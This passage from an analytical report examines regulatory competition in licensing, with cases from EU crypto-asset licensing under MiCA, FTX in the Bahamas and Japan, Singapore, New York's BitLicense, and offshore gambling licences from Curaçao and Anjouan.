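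The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review on the day it appeared, as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations" in applying MiCA. That phrase fits the middle of the review's three ratings but is a generous summary of all three, and the statement does not mention the lower rating for authorisation. The MFSA attributes its speed to having supervised crypto firms since 2018 under a law similar to MiCA. It also reports more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties for 2024. Those figures come from its general annual report, and the MFSA also supervises banks, insurers and funds, so they are weak evidence of how it supervises crypto firms. The penalties average under €7,000 per enforcement action, but some actions may not have carried a fine, and the MFSA says it prefers to make firms fix problems.

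The Maltese regulator's chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, hoped that the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta". His remark suggests that the regulator was interested in attracting firms.

The MFSA's account fits Morrison and White's theory, in which good firms seek out a skilled regulator, while the critics' account fits Sinn's. ESMA's review isn't enough to settle which is right, because it covers only one firm and one authority. Nobody has published a comparable review of a German or French licence, and Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* points out that ESMA addressed its recommendations to all the authorities, not just Malta's.

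Firms with bad records did not all go to Malta. OKX pleaded guilty in the United States in February 2025 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, a month after getting its Maltese licence. KuCoin, another large exchange, pleaded guilty to the same offence in January 2025 and got its EU licence that November from Austria, whose regulator was by then one of the loudest critics of lenient licensing.

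### Firms that tried one country after another

Better evidence of selection comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinated EU supervisors' work on money laundering until the end of 2025. In its *Report on tackling ML/TF risks in crypto-asset services through supervision* (2025), the EBA found that some crypto firms had applied for licences in countries where they expected easier entry requirements or weaker supervision. When an authority asked about their anti-money-laundering controls, these firms often failed to answer, withdrew the application and applied in another member state.

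The EBA describes individual cases without naming firms or countries. One firm applied in several member states within a short time. It withdrew wherever an authority asked questions or challenged the application, and began operating where none did. When one country ordered it to stop, it transferred its customers there to a sister company licensed in a second country. The first country's law allowed the sister company to keep serving them.

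A second firm had a national licence when it applied under MiCA in early 2025. The authority rejected the application because of serious weaknesses in the firm's anti-money-laundering controls. The firm appealed, and that country's law let it keep operating until a final decision. Meanwhile, it applied in another member state. A third firm had operated without permission in four member states at various times between 2019 and 2024. Warnings had little effect, and the authorities eventually ordered it to stop. It then showed interest in a MiCA licence in other countries, where officials found problems with its shareholders and governance.

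In all three cases, an authority had found something wrong, or at least started asking questions, before the firm tried another jurisdiction. This kind of evidence, which the Estonian figures lacked, shows that some careless firms do shop for licences.

The EBA relied on qualitative information, mostly from supervisors, and gives no count of the firms that engaged in forum shopping or of all the firms that applied. Supervisors are also more likely to notice a firm with bad controls that reapplies elsewhere than a good firm that chose the same country because its officials are responsive. The EBA is careful about motive in the second case, which it calls "potential" forum shopping. The worst firms clearly use lenient authorities, but the firms those authorities license could still be about as careful as average.

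The first of these firms didn't need to know which authority was lenient, because it could find out by applying. Repeated applications are a problem even if no authority is lax. Suppose 27 equally competent authorities each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a particular bad applicant, and their mistakes are independent. That applicant has a 23 per cent chance of getting a licence if it applies to five of them, and a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁷) if it applies to all 27. Good firms usually get a licence at the first attempt, so those that keep trying are disproportionately bad.

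Real authorities look at the same documents, so their mistakes are not independent, and few firms could afford 27 applications. The calculation also shows how important it is for authorities to tell each other about refusals and withdrawals, because a second authority that knows why the first one objected can ask about the same problems. The EBA describes one firm that gave different authorities inconsistent information, some of which also contradicted public records. The firm turned out to be run jointly by more than 20 separate entities.

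MiCA let existing firms keep operating under national law until 1 July 2026 at the latest, though each country could shorten this transitional period. According to the EBA, some firms may have sought national licences just before the switch to MiCA to benefit from a longer transition, and some member states actively encouraged this to spread out their own workload. Firms that were refused a licence also entered the market through other companies. One bought a stake in a licensed competitor, kept it just below the size that would have triggered an official check, and transferred its customers to that competitor.

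### Who should supervise

On 15 September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian market regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. Their joint paper, *European crypto-asset markets' framework*, reports "significant differences in implementation" between countries in MiCA's first months. The regulators accept that running a European business from one member state is "legitimate in itself", but warn that it could encourage competition between supervisors. They add that efforts to make national authorities behave alike quickly reach their limits. The paper names no lenient country and gives no figures for the differences.

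Under MiCA, the home authority of a large crypto firm has to report on it to ESMA, but ESMA can't take over supervision. The three regulators wanted ESMA to license, supervise and punish such firms itself. The EU already has similar central supervision for its biggest banks, through the European Central Bank (ECB), and for major stablecoins, through the EBA. Because the ten largest platforms handle about 90 per cent of crypto trading, a central supervisor could cover most of the market by supervising a few companies.

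The three authorities also described a loophole in MiCA that central supervision alone would not close. Some groups get a licence for a European broker that only passes customers' orders to an exchange outside the EU. The customer deals with a licensed firm, but the trading happens where European rules on market abuse and system failures don't apply. The authorities proposed requiring brokers to use platforms that are subject to MiCA or equivalent rules. In an interview with Reuters, the president of the French regulator did not rule out a further step, refusing to accept licences from other EU countries, which would have been legally doubtful.

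The MFSA objected to central supervision. It argued that it was too early to judge because MiCA had applied for only nine months, and that another layer of supervision could harm competitiveness and innovation. A longer version of its case, in AML Intelligence (2025), adds that risks differ between member states and that local authorities are often better placed to monitor firms.

The argument about timing was somewhat persuasive in 2025. The argument about local knowledge is weaker for an exchange that can operate across the EU on its Maltese licence. The MFSA is close to the firm's Maltese office, but the customers are spread across Europe and the technology may be elsewhere. The MFSA's experience is a better argument, and ESMA's own reviewers vouched for it. ESMA would have to hire or borrow people who know the industry, some of whom work in Valletta. But even an experienced national supervisor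 has most reason to care about losses in its own country, whereas ESMA answers for customers in every member state.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving supervision of all crypto service firms to ESMA, as part of a wider package on financial markets. National finance ministers agreed a narrower position on 9 October 2026, under which only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a public affairs firm's newsletter, puts their number at ten to fifteen. He adds that national authorities could still use ESMA's board of supervisors to pause most of the decisions that move to its new executive board.

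The ECB sided with the Commission on 18 November, calling for ESMA to authorise and sanction every crypto firm in the EU (Maldonado, 2026, *El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA*). The European Parliament's economic committee took a position closer to that of the governments. On 7 December it voted 38 to 8 for a text that gives ESMA supervision of the significant crypto firms, with national authorities keeping some of the work while ESMA builds up its staff (The Brussels Times, 2026, *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes*). National authorities, including Malta's, keep their powers until Parliament and the governments agree on a final law.

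Such a law would stop the biggest exchanges, which have most of the customers, from choosing their supervisor, but smaller firms could still choose. MiCA currently counts a crypto firm as significant if it has 15 million active users in the EU. The new law may set a different test, but no firm in Estonia would have come close to that threshold in 2021, when the country's 253 active firms had only 2 million active customers between them. An exchange like zondacrypto would probably still have been free to seek a licence in Cyprus.

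## Crypto exchanges in the Bahamas, Singapore and New York

Outside the EU, a crypto licence does not automatically let a firm serve customers in other countries, so a small jurisdiction has to attract exchanges with something other than access to foreign customers. In 2020 the Bahamas passed a law specifically for the crypto industry, and a year later it attracted FTX, then one of the largest exchanges in the world. Singapore invited crypto firms but licensed few of them. Since 2015, New York has required a licence from any crypto business that serves New Yorkers, wherever it is based.

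### FTX in the Bahamas

Tourism and offshore finance account for about 70 per cent of the Bahamian economy, and Hurricane Dorian and the pandemic showed the risk of relying on them. The government wanted a financial technology industry as well, and the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act of 2020 was part of that effort. The law, which Lee Reiners describes in Duke University's *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026), required exchanges, wallet providers and issuers of new coins to register with the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, meet capital standards, guard against money laundering and maintain internal controls. On paper, it also banned or restricted much of what FTX later turned out to be doing.

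FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Nassau in 2021. It set up a Bahamian subsidiary in July, which the Commission approved in September. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, praised the law and promised to work closely with local regulators. The country also had low taxes, a single regulator, politicians who were easy to reach and much lighter quarantine rules than Hong Kong, and a careful exchange could have moved for the same reasons.

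Fourteen months after the approval, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay. About $8 billion was missing, and much of it had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

The Commission supervised one subsidiary in a group of more than a hundred companies. It did not regulate Alameda, and Reiners argues that it lacked the staff and expertise to oversee a business of FTX's size. It froze the subsidiary's assets on 10 November 2022, the day before the group filed for bankruptcy, but only after an FTX executive had told it that customers' money had gone to Alameda.

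Bahamian officials later admitted the law had "gaps", and a new version in 2024 set stricter requirements for custody, governance, disclosure and customer protection. If Reiners is right that the main problem was enforcement, the new law will help only as far as the Commission can enforce it.

### Was FTX avoiding American law?

After FTX collapsed, Brian Armstrong, the head of the American exchange Coinbase, blamed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that its failure to write clear rules had driven most crypto trading offshore. Reiners replies that the SEC had made clear that it treated most cryptocurrencies as securities, and that an exchange that accepted this would have had to give up profitable conflicts of interest. Coinbase stayed in the United States and fought the SEC in court, while FTX chose a country whose rules suited its business. Reiners was arguing against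 a crypto bill that a Senate committee was due to consider the next day, so his account is partly advocacy.

American rules do not explain why FTX chose the Bahamas. Both sides believe those rules kept FTX out of the United States, and they disagree about whether the rules were unclear or merely unwelcome. But FTX moved to the Bahamas from Hong Kong, not the United States. American securities law applies to foreign exchanges that serve Americans, so FTX officially barred Americans from its main exchange and served them through a separate company, which it could have done from almost any country.

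FTX also fooled many people outside the Bahamas. Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, spent about eight months examining FTX and lost $275 million. Regulators in Cyprus and Dubai also approved FTX companies. This suggests that a stricter regulator might have let FTX in too, but it doesn't explain why FTX wanted to be in the Bahamas.

The timing of the fraud is better evidence of selection. FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified at the trial that since 2019 the exchange's software had allowed Alameda to withdraw more than it had deposited. FTX was run from Hong Kong at the time, so Bahamian law can't have made it dishonest. A few months before FTX left, Hong Kong announced that it would license all crypto exchanges and restrict them to professional investors. The Bahamas therefore attracted a firm that was already careless, possibly because Hong Kong was about to tighten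 its rules. But one firm doesn't show whether the other companies that registered in the Bahamas were worse than average.

### The same owner under Japanese rules

FTX also owned an exchange in Japan, whose customers got their assets back within months. Japan had tightened its rules after large thefts from two exchanges, Mt. Gox and Coincheck. An exchange there must put customers' cash in trust, keep their crypto separate from its own, and hold nearly all of the customers' crypto in wallets that aren't connected to the internet.

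FTX entered the Japanese market in 2022 by buying Liquid, a licensed exchange, and renamed it FTX Japan. When the group collapsed that November, the Japanese authorities ordered the subsidiary to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan's customers could withdraw again from 21 February 2023. Customers of the main exchange waited until 2025 for their first payments, which were based on crypto prices at the time of the bankruptcy, although Bitcoin had risen more than fivefold since then.

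The two exchanges had the same owner, so the owner's character can't explain why customers' assets survived in one and not in the other. The difference seems to come from the rules. Customers' assets were also intact at LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX had bought in 2021, where the regulator also required the exchange to keep them separate.

The comparison is imperfect because FTX had bought both businesses with their own staff and systems, which earlier managers had built to satisfy strict regulators. FTX had also owned the Japanese exchange for only about seven months, and that exchange held much less money than the main one. Bankman-Fried may have had too little time or reason to take money from it.

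FTX could enter Japan by buying a firm that had already passed the regulator's checks, but Japan's rules still worked because they limited what a bad owner could do. Estonia had no comparable limits on zondacrypto.

### Singapore's invitation and its refusals

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, wanted to attract leading crypto firms but made licences hard to get. Ravi Menon, then its head, acknowledged in *Yes to digital asset innovation, no to cryptocurrency speculation* (2022) that this looked like a mixed signal. He explained that MAS wanted firms that used the technology for things like payments and trade finance, but wanted to discourage the public from speculating on coins. In January 2022 MAS restricted crypto advertising in public places, which led to the removal of bitcoin cash machines. Applicants complained that licensing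 was "a slow and tedious ordeal". Menon replied that many of them were unfamiliar with the risks of illicit finance, and that MAS gave priority to those with strong risk management and something to contribute to the local industry.

Digital Money Box's *Singapore's Central Bank* reports that about 170 firms had applied for crypto licences in Singapore by spring 2022, and that more than 100 had already failed to meet the requirements. Forkast, covering the same conference appearance by Menon, reports that close to 100 applicants were still waiting. These figures can't both be right unless the outlets counted different things, but both outlets report few approvals. Binance withdrew its application in December 2021. By the end of 2024, about 30 crypto firms had licences.

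Singapore was strict mainly because officials examined each applicant closely, which Morrison and White would count as skill. The capital requirement was a smaller obstacle. A larger crypto firm needs base capital of S$250,000, or roughly €170,000, according to Hammer in *Structural Themes in Global Digital Asset Regulation*. That is less than Malta used to require from an exchange and less than Estonia required from some firms after 2022.

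Such scrutiny should affect which firms get in, but the refusals don't prove that MAS rejected the right ones. An honest start-up without a compliance department could also have failed the screening. Louis Chua, an opposition member of parliament, hoped that MAS would devote more resources to supporting the industry's development. In *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, he pointed to the four-month target that MAS set itself for other financial licences. A researcher could test the screening by following the rejected firms abroad and comparing their later records with those of the accepted firms, but nobody seems to have done this.

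### Failures without a full licence

In May 2022 the cryptocurrency Luna and TerraUSD, a related coin meant to stay at one dollar, lost nearly all their value. Their issuer, Terraform Labs, was registered in Singapore. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund, and Vauld, a crypto lender, got into trouble soon afterwards, and the press described all three companies as Singaporean. Ravi Menon, then head of Singapore's financial regulator, objected that these firms had "little to do" with the country's crypto regulation, as CoinDesk's *'Singapore-based' Crypto Firms Leading Market Meltdown Were Not Regulated* (2022) reports.

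He was largely right about licences. Malay Mail (2022) reports that Terraform Labs and the Luna Foundation Guard, which held reserves to support TerraUSD, had no licence or exemption and had not applied for either. Three Arrows was a less clear case because it was registered with MAS as a fund manager, which carries lighter requirements than a full licence. In June 2022 MAS reprimanded it for giving false information and managing more money than its registration allowed. Asia Financial reports criticism that MAS had missed the fund's failings during a year-long investigation.

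MAS can less easily distance itself from Hodlnaut, another crypto lender, because it had approved the firm's licence application in principle in March 2022. Hodlnaut stopped withdrawals that August, and court-appointed managers later found that it had lost about $190 million on TerraUSD and played down its exposure. MAS's checks had not revealed the problem, though Hodlnaut never received a full licence.

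These failures show that a jurisdiction with a strict licence can still attract careless firms if they can operate there without it. Terraform Labs got a respectable address without having to follow the rules that MAS enforced on licensed exchanges. That is consistent with adverse selection, but the firms may have had other reasons for choosing Singapore. South Korea banned sales of new coins in 2017, and Korean founders like Terraform's often set up companies in Singapore instead.

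### Firms with only foreign customers

Singapore closed part of this gap on 30 June 2025, when it began requiring a licence for firms that operated from Singapore but dealt in cryptocurrencies or tokenised securities only for customers abroad. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) warned that it would generally refuse to grant one, because such firms carry a higher risk of money laundering and it can't supervise them effectively if most of their activity takes place elsewhere (MAS, 2025). Firms already licensed to serve customers in Singapore could continue to serve customers abroad too.

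CMS's *Singapore's June 30 Hard Deadline for Crypto Firms Serving Overseas Customers* (2025) points out that parliament had passed the law in 2022 and that Singapore was bringing it into force in stages, although some headlines called the move a U-turn. There was no transition period. MAS rarely grants a licence, and a firm that receives one needs a compliance officer in Singapore, minimum capital and an annual audit (Goh, 2025).

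Estonia had licensed hundreds of firms of the kind Singapore now refuses. Requiring a firm to have some local customers reduces the temptation Sinn describes, because part of the damage would fall on the supervisor's own public, though MAS did not give this reason for the rule. The safeguard is weak if a firm can satisfy it with a handful of local accounts.

MAS knew of only "a very small number" of firms that would have to stop. Press reports in June 2025 named the exchanges Bitget and Bybit among those considering moving staff from Singapore to places such as Dubai and Hong Kong. If they moved, the rule would have displaced some business, but that would not show the business was unusually careless.

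### New York's licence and venture capital

Applicants for New York's licence, the BitLicense, must submit detailed business plans and financial statements and meet capital requirements. The rule applies to exchanges that serve New York customers, wherever the exchanges are based, and several gave up those customers in August 2015 to avoid it. They included Kraken, which is still in business, and Bitfinex, which later paid $18.5 million to settle claims that it had hidden huge losses. The cost of the licence evidently put off firms of different kinds.

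*Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024) examines whether such rules drive investment away. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Its index of American state laws on crypto counts how many of 15 types of law each state had in force in each month from January 2010 to December 2022. A state gets a point for requiring a special crypto licence, but also for letting its banks hold crypto or for accepting taxes and fees in it, so a state that is friendly to the industry can have a high score. The 2025 revision describes the index as a measure of how comprehensive a state's rules are, although some of its table titles still use the word "stringency".

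In states with large financial sectors, an increase of one standard deviation in the index (about 1.4 laws across the whole sample) was associated with roughly 30 per cent more investment in crypto firms, nearly all of it venture capital. The link was not significant in other states. Wyoming passed many crypto laws but saw no sustained rise in funding.

Investors and founders may have pushed for laws in the states where they already planned to do business, so the laws did not necessarily attract the money. Aquilina and colleagues also found that more lobbying by crypto firms was followed by more regulation, especially in financial centres.

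To better estimate the effect of the BitLicense, the study compares crypto firms based in New York with similar firms in other states, from two years before the license to two years after. It matches the firms, 152 in all, on age, line of business, type of deal, the chief executive's sex and education, and the state's score on the index. The two groups' fundraising had followed similar paths before 2015, but two years later the New York firms had raised 1.4 times as much as the others on average. The simplest estimate puts the gain at $1.1 million per firm.

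That average gain is no longer statistically significant once the study controls for the firms' characteristics. The result for start-ups is more robust: they raised about 22 per cent more, or $925,000. Foreign investors and those who didn't specialise in crypto increased their investments in New York firms particularly strongly. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the rules helped outsiders judge firms they knew little about. Their explanation resembles Haufler and Maier's theory of how a national standard affects banks' reputations.

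The study sorts firms by headquarters location, but a Californian exchange with customers in New York also needed a BitLicense. Some firms in the comparison group were therefore under the same rules, which weakens the comparison. The study also doesn't measure what happened to the firms that obtained a licence.

The study by Aquilina and colleagues provides little evidence about whether New York attracted more careful firms. They looked for young companies moving to the state, but the data were too sparse because only about 2.5 per cent of American firms in one set of filings changed location during the period. They found that, among young firms in New York, the additional money went mainly to those still operating in October 2023. This suggests that investors chose better, but it doesn't show that the surviving firms were careful, since an exchange can mislead its customers for years and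 stay in business.

### Fake trades on licensed and unlicensed exchanges

*Crypto wash trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines the conduct of exchanges. In wash trading, the same person or company is on both sides of a sale, which makes the exchange look busier although nothing really changes hands. Websites ranked exchanges by trading volume, and new customers used the rankings. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange with 70 per cent fake volume could rise by at least 25 places.

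They collected about 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges (Coinbase, Gemini and Bitstamp) had a BitLicense, and the study treats the other 26 as unregulated. It then looks for three patterns that real trading usually produces:

- **First digits.** In many natural sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and under 5 per cent begin with 9, a regularity called Benford's law. On Coinbase, 32.75 per cent of bitcoin trades began with 1.
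- **Round sizes.** People like round numbers. On Bitstamp, 16.4 per cent of trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, while no unrounded size in that range exceeded 2.5 per cent. Software that generates fake trades of random sizes doesn't produce such peaks.
- **Very large trades.** In ordinary financial markets, the number of trades falls at a predictable rate as their size increases.

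The licensed exchanges passed every test. The ten unlicensed exchanges with the most web traffic failed more than 20 per cent of theirs, and the 16 smaller ones failed more than 60 per cent.

Cong and colleagues estimated fake trading by first using the licensed exchanges to work out how many unrounded trades normally accompany a given volume of round ones. They counted any excess of unrounded trades on the other exchanges as fake. By this measure, wash trading made up 53 per cent of volume on the larger unlicensed exchanges and 82 per cent on the smaller ones. The method assumes that the licensed exchanges are honest, so it can't prove that they are. As a check, they used two of the licensed exchanges to estimate fake trading on the third and got less than 5 per cent on average.

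Licensed exchanges handled under 3 per cent of reported trading in 2022. If 77.5 per cent of the rest was fake, which is the study's overall estimate for 2019, their share of real trading was about 12 per cent. Even then, New York's rules did not cover most trading.

The large gap in conduct could come from selection, the rules or both, and Cong and colleagues don't claim to know which. New York requires detailed records of every trade and punishes violations, which may deter exchanges from faking. Alternatively, the exchanges willing to apply for a licence may have been those that never intended to fake trades. Age could also explain part of the gap, though far from all of it. All three licensed exchanges were at least five years old, and unlicensed exchanges of that age faked about 48 per cent of their volume, compared with 81 per cent for younger ones.

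Comparing the same exchange before and after it got a licence would help, but the data cover only four months, when all three licensed exchanges already had theirs. An earlier version of the study, *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), mentions that Coinbase was later fined for wash trading. American regulators found that an employee had traded with himself in 2016, and that two of the company's own trading programs had sometimes traded with each other between 2015 and 2018. Coinbase got its BitLicense in January 2017, after some of these fake trades had taken place, and the licence did not stop them immediately.

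## Remote gambling licences, from Curaçao to Britain

Small jurisdictions were licensing online casinos long before anyone licensed a crypto exchange. Curaçao, a Caribbean island of about 155,000 people in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, passed its licensing law in 1993 and became the best known of them. The companies it licenses serve customers abroad, mostly in countries with their own gambling laws. Since then, Curaçao has tightened its rules and a cheaper rival has appeared. Britain, one of the largest markets, has stopped accepting licences issued elsewhere.

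### Curaçao's master licences

The government of Curaçao left the licensing of online casinos to four private companies, which held master licences and sold sub-licences to operators (Menary and Kunti, 2026, *The island that licenses illegal betting around the world*). Each company collected fees from the applicants it checked, so it lost a sale whenever it turned one away. Little of the money reached the public. A prominent critic of the later reform says one of the reform's two main goals was to get licence fees into the treasury.

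The investigative journalist David Davidson (2023) found "a complete absence of any form of state supervision" in Curaçao. The licence holders were mailbox companies represented by trust offices, local firms that administer companies for foreigners. Estonia's corporate service providers did similar work for crypto firms, but an official still had to issue the licence.

At least one group of owners seems to have chosen the island for this reason. An insider from a gambling empire in Northern Cyprus said Curaçao let it set up businesses without anyone asking where the money came from, according to Davidson's reporting with the journalists' network OCCRP. Firms rarely state such a motive, but this is only one man's account of one business. In 2024 an undercover Swedish radio reporter asked a public relations adviser representing the island on its licensing reform about serving Swedes without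 a Swedish licence. She said Curaçao made "lower demands" than Sweden on responsible gambling and money laundering.

Players with a grievance mostly had to go to court, and a judgment in their favour could go unpaid. In 2023 German judges ordered Rabidi, a Curaçao company with a turnover of €343 million the year before, to repay a player's losses because it had no German licence. Investigate Europe's *Soft2bet* reports that he was still waiting for the money two years later. Rabidi had gone bankrupt in Curaçao after a series of similar lawsuits, and its assets had already moved elsewhere.

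### Player protection by licence

Studies of how casinos treat players rarely isolate the effect of the licence. Andrade, Sharman and colleagues (2022), in *Safer Gambling and Consumer Protection Failings*, visited 40 popular casinos that take cryptocurrency. They opened accounts, recorded what each site asked for and offered, and messaged each one saying they felt addicted and sometimes couldn't control their spending.

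None of the 40 operators verified a new user's identity, and 35 per cent asked for no more than an email address. Fifteen offered no safer-gambling tools, such as deposit limits, and another eight offered only one. Nearly two-thirds of the operators tested for this kept emailing promotions after the message about addiction.

Nineteen of the 40 casinos held a valid licence, but none of the 40 checked identity at sign-up. Since 2019, casinos with a British licence have had to verify a customer's age before any gambling. But they rarely take cryptocurrency, so a comparison with them would mix the effect of the licence with that of the business model. Slabczynski points out in a review of the study that the researchers made no deposits, so they may have missed some features.

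British-licensed sites have weaknesses too. A study of them cited in *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges* found that 30 per cent showed their safer-gambling links in a colour that barely stood out from the background, and that on 90 per cent, typing "limit" into the search bar did not lead to the tools for setting one. *Analyzing Consumer Protection for Gamblers Across Different Online Gambling Operators* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) audited 50 leading operators and found that their practices had generally improved over three years of growing regulatory pressure. That would be an effect of the rules if the same firms had improved, but the list of leading operators changes. Catania also worked for a gambling company.

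Many gambling sites on foreign blacklists are based in Curaçao. At least 20 of 22 websites that Sweden's regulator had banned were based there, according to Vixio's *Curaçao 'Licensees' Clog Gambling Blacklists, Rile Regulators*. Curaçao Chronicle reports that 38.5 per cent of the blacklisted gambling sites Vixio could trace worldwide were there. But one estimate from 2021 linked more than 10,000 web domains to Curaçao licences, so the island would have a large share of any list of casinos. Regulators also blacklist sites for lacking a local licence, whether or not those sites pay their winners.

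Britain's national register, Gamstop, lets people bar themselves from all British-licensed gambling sites. Vixio also found a marketing website that listed "UK Casinos Not on Gamstop", and nine of the ten casinos it described claimed a Curaçao licence. This finding is harder to explain by size alone. Such casinos advertise to people who have tried to stop gambling. A careful firm would gain nothing from this trade, so a licence that permits it is more useful to a careless one.

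### The 2024 law and its first results

In 2020 the Dutch government made its Covid-19 relief for Curaçao conditional on reforms, including a clean-up of gambling, as Thomas-Akoo reports. The island's Advisory Council criticised the resulting bill in one of the longest opinions it had ever published and argued that it should not go to parliament in that form. Parliament passed the bill in December 2024 by 13 votes to 6.

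The law, known by its Dutch initials LOK, abolished sub-licences. Operators now apply to a public regulator, the Curaçao Gaming Authority (CGA), which must check their owners' backgrounds and finances. *Curacao* (Muscat, 2025) puts the annual fees at €47,450, plus a basic application fee of €4,592. Running an unlicensed casino from the island can bring up to four years in prison. According to Mondaq, the LOK's local-substance rules require an operator to have one key employee on the island within four years and three within five. The CGA has postponed compliance with these rules until April 2027.

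The CGA announced in Curaçao Chronicle's *1 Year of the LOK* (2025) that by 17 December 2025 it had granted 604 provisional licences, 551 to operators and the rest to suppliers. It had rejected 139 applications, a little under a fifth of those it had decided. Another 37 firms had applied from scratch under the new rules, so nearly all the licence holders had come through the transition from the old system.

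The CGA's register for 21 September 2026 had 665 entries:

- It marked 281 as still under assessment, and 276 of those had passed their printed expiry date, by a median of 109 days (Curaçao Chronicle's *42% of Curaçao Online Gaming Licences Remain ‘Under Assessment’*).
- Another 207 were indefinite licences. The CGA had issued 163 of these on a single day, the law's first anniversary (Curaçao Chronicle's *163 Curaçao Gaming Licences Became ‘Indefinite’ on Same Day*).
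- Fifty had ended at the operator's own request. A separate enforcement register showed 31 licences that the CGA had revoked and one that it had declined to extend (Curaçao Chronicle's *CGA Records Operator-Requested and Regulatory Revocations in Separate Gaming Registers*).

Curaçao's reform has been much gentler on the firms that applied than Estonia's 2022 law was, although the register can't show how many of the old sub-licence holders never applied.

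A leak later showed how the CGA had reached some of its decisions. A German security researcher broke into its licensing system, and in September 2026 the Dutch outlet Follow the Money and its partners published articles based on the documents. They identified about 800 owners of nearly 650 licensed companies, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Massive Leak Exposes Owners Behind Hundreds of Curaçao-Licensed Gambling Companies*. In dozens of applications, the CGA's assessors raised potentially serious questions, the company answered vaguely or incompletely, and the final advice was still that it could have a licence. Some declared owners didn't appear rich enough to own a casino, which suggests they may have been fronts for somebody else.

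The CGA did not dispute that it had licensed firms while questions about them were outstanding. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Investigation*, it replied that it had decided, under the finance minister's responsibility, to let operators comply in stages. Marcel Pheijffer, a Dutch professor of forensic accountancy who examined several files, objected that a regulator should investigate before it approves. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, had similarly criticised Malta's regulator over one crypto firm. The journalists don't give a failure rate for all the applications, so we can't tell from the files what proportion of Curaçao's licence holders should have failed.

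The CGA's small staff makes closer checks difficult. Menary and Kunti's sources put it at fewer than 30 people, not counting outside technical help, for more than 600 licences. Who ran the process is also disputed. In November 2024 a forensic investigator filed a 400-page criminal complaint against the then finance minister over the provisional licences. He also claimed that Random Consulting, a Maltese firm working on the reform, was in effect choosing which licences to approve. The company denies this, and prosecutors had brought no charges when Menary and Kunti published their article.

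After the leak, the CGA scrapped its online licensing portal but kept adding licences to its register, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Curaçao Keeps Licensing Without Its Portal*. New rules for suppliers take effect on 24 December 2026, but the CGA has said it generally won't enforce them yet because of delays with the portal (Tupikova (2026), in *Curaçao Regulator Eases Supplier Licence Enforcement Deadline*).

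### The cheaper licence from Anjouan

Operators that find the new regime too slow or expensive can instead get a licence from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, off East Africa. The licence seller Legarithm advertises a "30-day Curaçao-to-Anjouan migration plan". *Curacao Gambling Regulation Overhaul*, an article by Drapii on the company's website, offers an Anjouan licence in four to eight weeks from €17,828 a year.

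| Licence | Fixed yearly fee | Licences | Regulator's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anjouan | about €17,800 | over 1,300 (February 2026) | a handful |
| Curaçao | €47,450 | 617 (July 2026) | fewer than 30 |
| Malta | €25,000, plus payments that rise with revenue | over 300 | about 170 |

The number of Anjouan licence holders rose from under 500 in 2025 to over 1,000 that autumn and over 1,300 by February 2026, according to Play the Game's *Explosion in offshore licence providers is a key enabler of illegal betting* (2026). The article also reports that many firms left Curaçao after its reform, mostly for Anjouan, but that this movement had stopped and even reversed in the six months before April 2026. If so, firms leaving Curaçao can't explain why Anjouan added some 300 licences that winter. The additional licence holders probably include new firms and firms from the Philippines, which has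 banned its offshore gambling operators, and the Isle of Man, which has revoked licences after a scandal over a group of Chinese criminals.

Some firms' moves between licensing jurisdictions can be traced. A Curaçao court declared the company behind the crypto casino BC.Game bankrupt in November 2024, after players claimed it owed them money. BC.Game gave up its Curaçao licence and continued under one from Anjouan. But firms don't always give up one island's licence when they get another's. Play the Game lists the betting group 1xBet among Anjouan's licence holders, but Menary and Kunti still found it using Curaçao licences later in the year.

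The obvious test would be to look for the 139 applicants that Curaçao rejected among Anjouan's licence holders, but this would be hard to do. When Play the Game checked Anjouan companies at random, it found almost nothing about them, and the few it could trace were shell companies in secretive jurisdictions.

For an additional €10,000, sellers of Anjouan licences will supply a nominee shareholder and a nominee director, so that the real owners' names appear nowhere. Some honest people value privacy, but the service is worth most to an owner who would fail a background check. A low fee attracts honest and dishonest firms alike, whereas this service comes closer than anything else on offer in the licence trade to selecting for firms with something to hide.

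The government of the Comoros says Anjouan's gambling licences have no legal basis. In October 2026 it said it had identified British citizens in connection with the trade, and it asked Britain for help (Tupikova, 2026, *Comoros Calls Anjouan Licences Illegal and Asks UK for Help*). The dispute dates from when Anjouan had broken away from the Comoros and set up its own offshore authority. The island rejoined in 2002, and later banking laws removed the authority's powers, but it still keeps a register that includes gambling sites (Irish Examiner, *Gambling sites with ‘fake’ licences are targeting Irish users*). At least three bodies have claimed to license gambling from the island.

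Anjouan's main licensing body, Anjouan Gaming, says it vets applicants' finances and key staff, screens them against sanctions lists and press reports, and turns some away, according to Focus Gaming News' *Anjouan gambling regulator responds to global criticism of licensing regime*. In January 2026 it issued stricter rules for licence holders. Industry sources told Play the Game they had seen no sign of enforcement.

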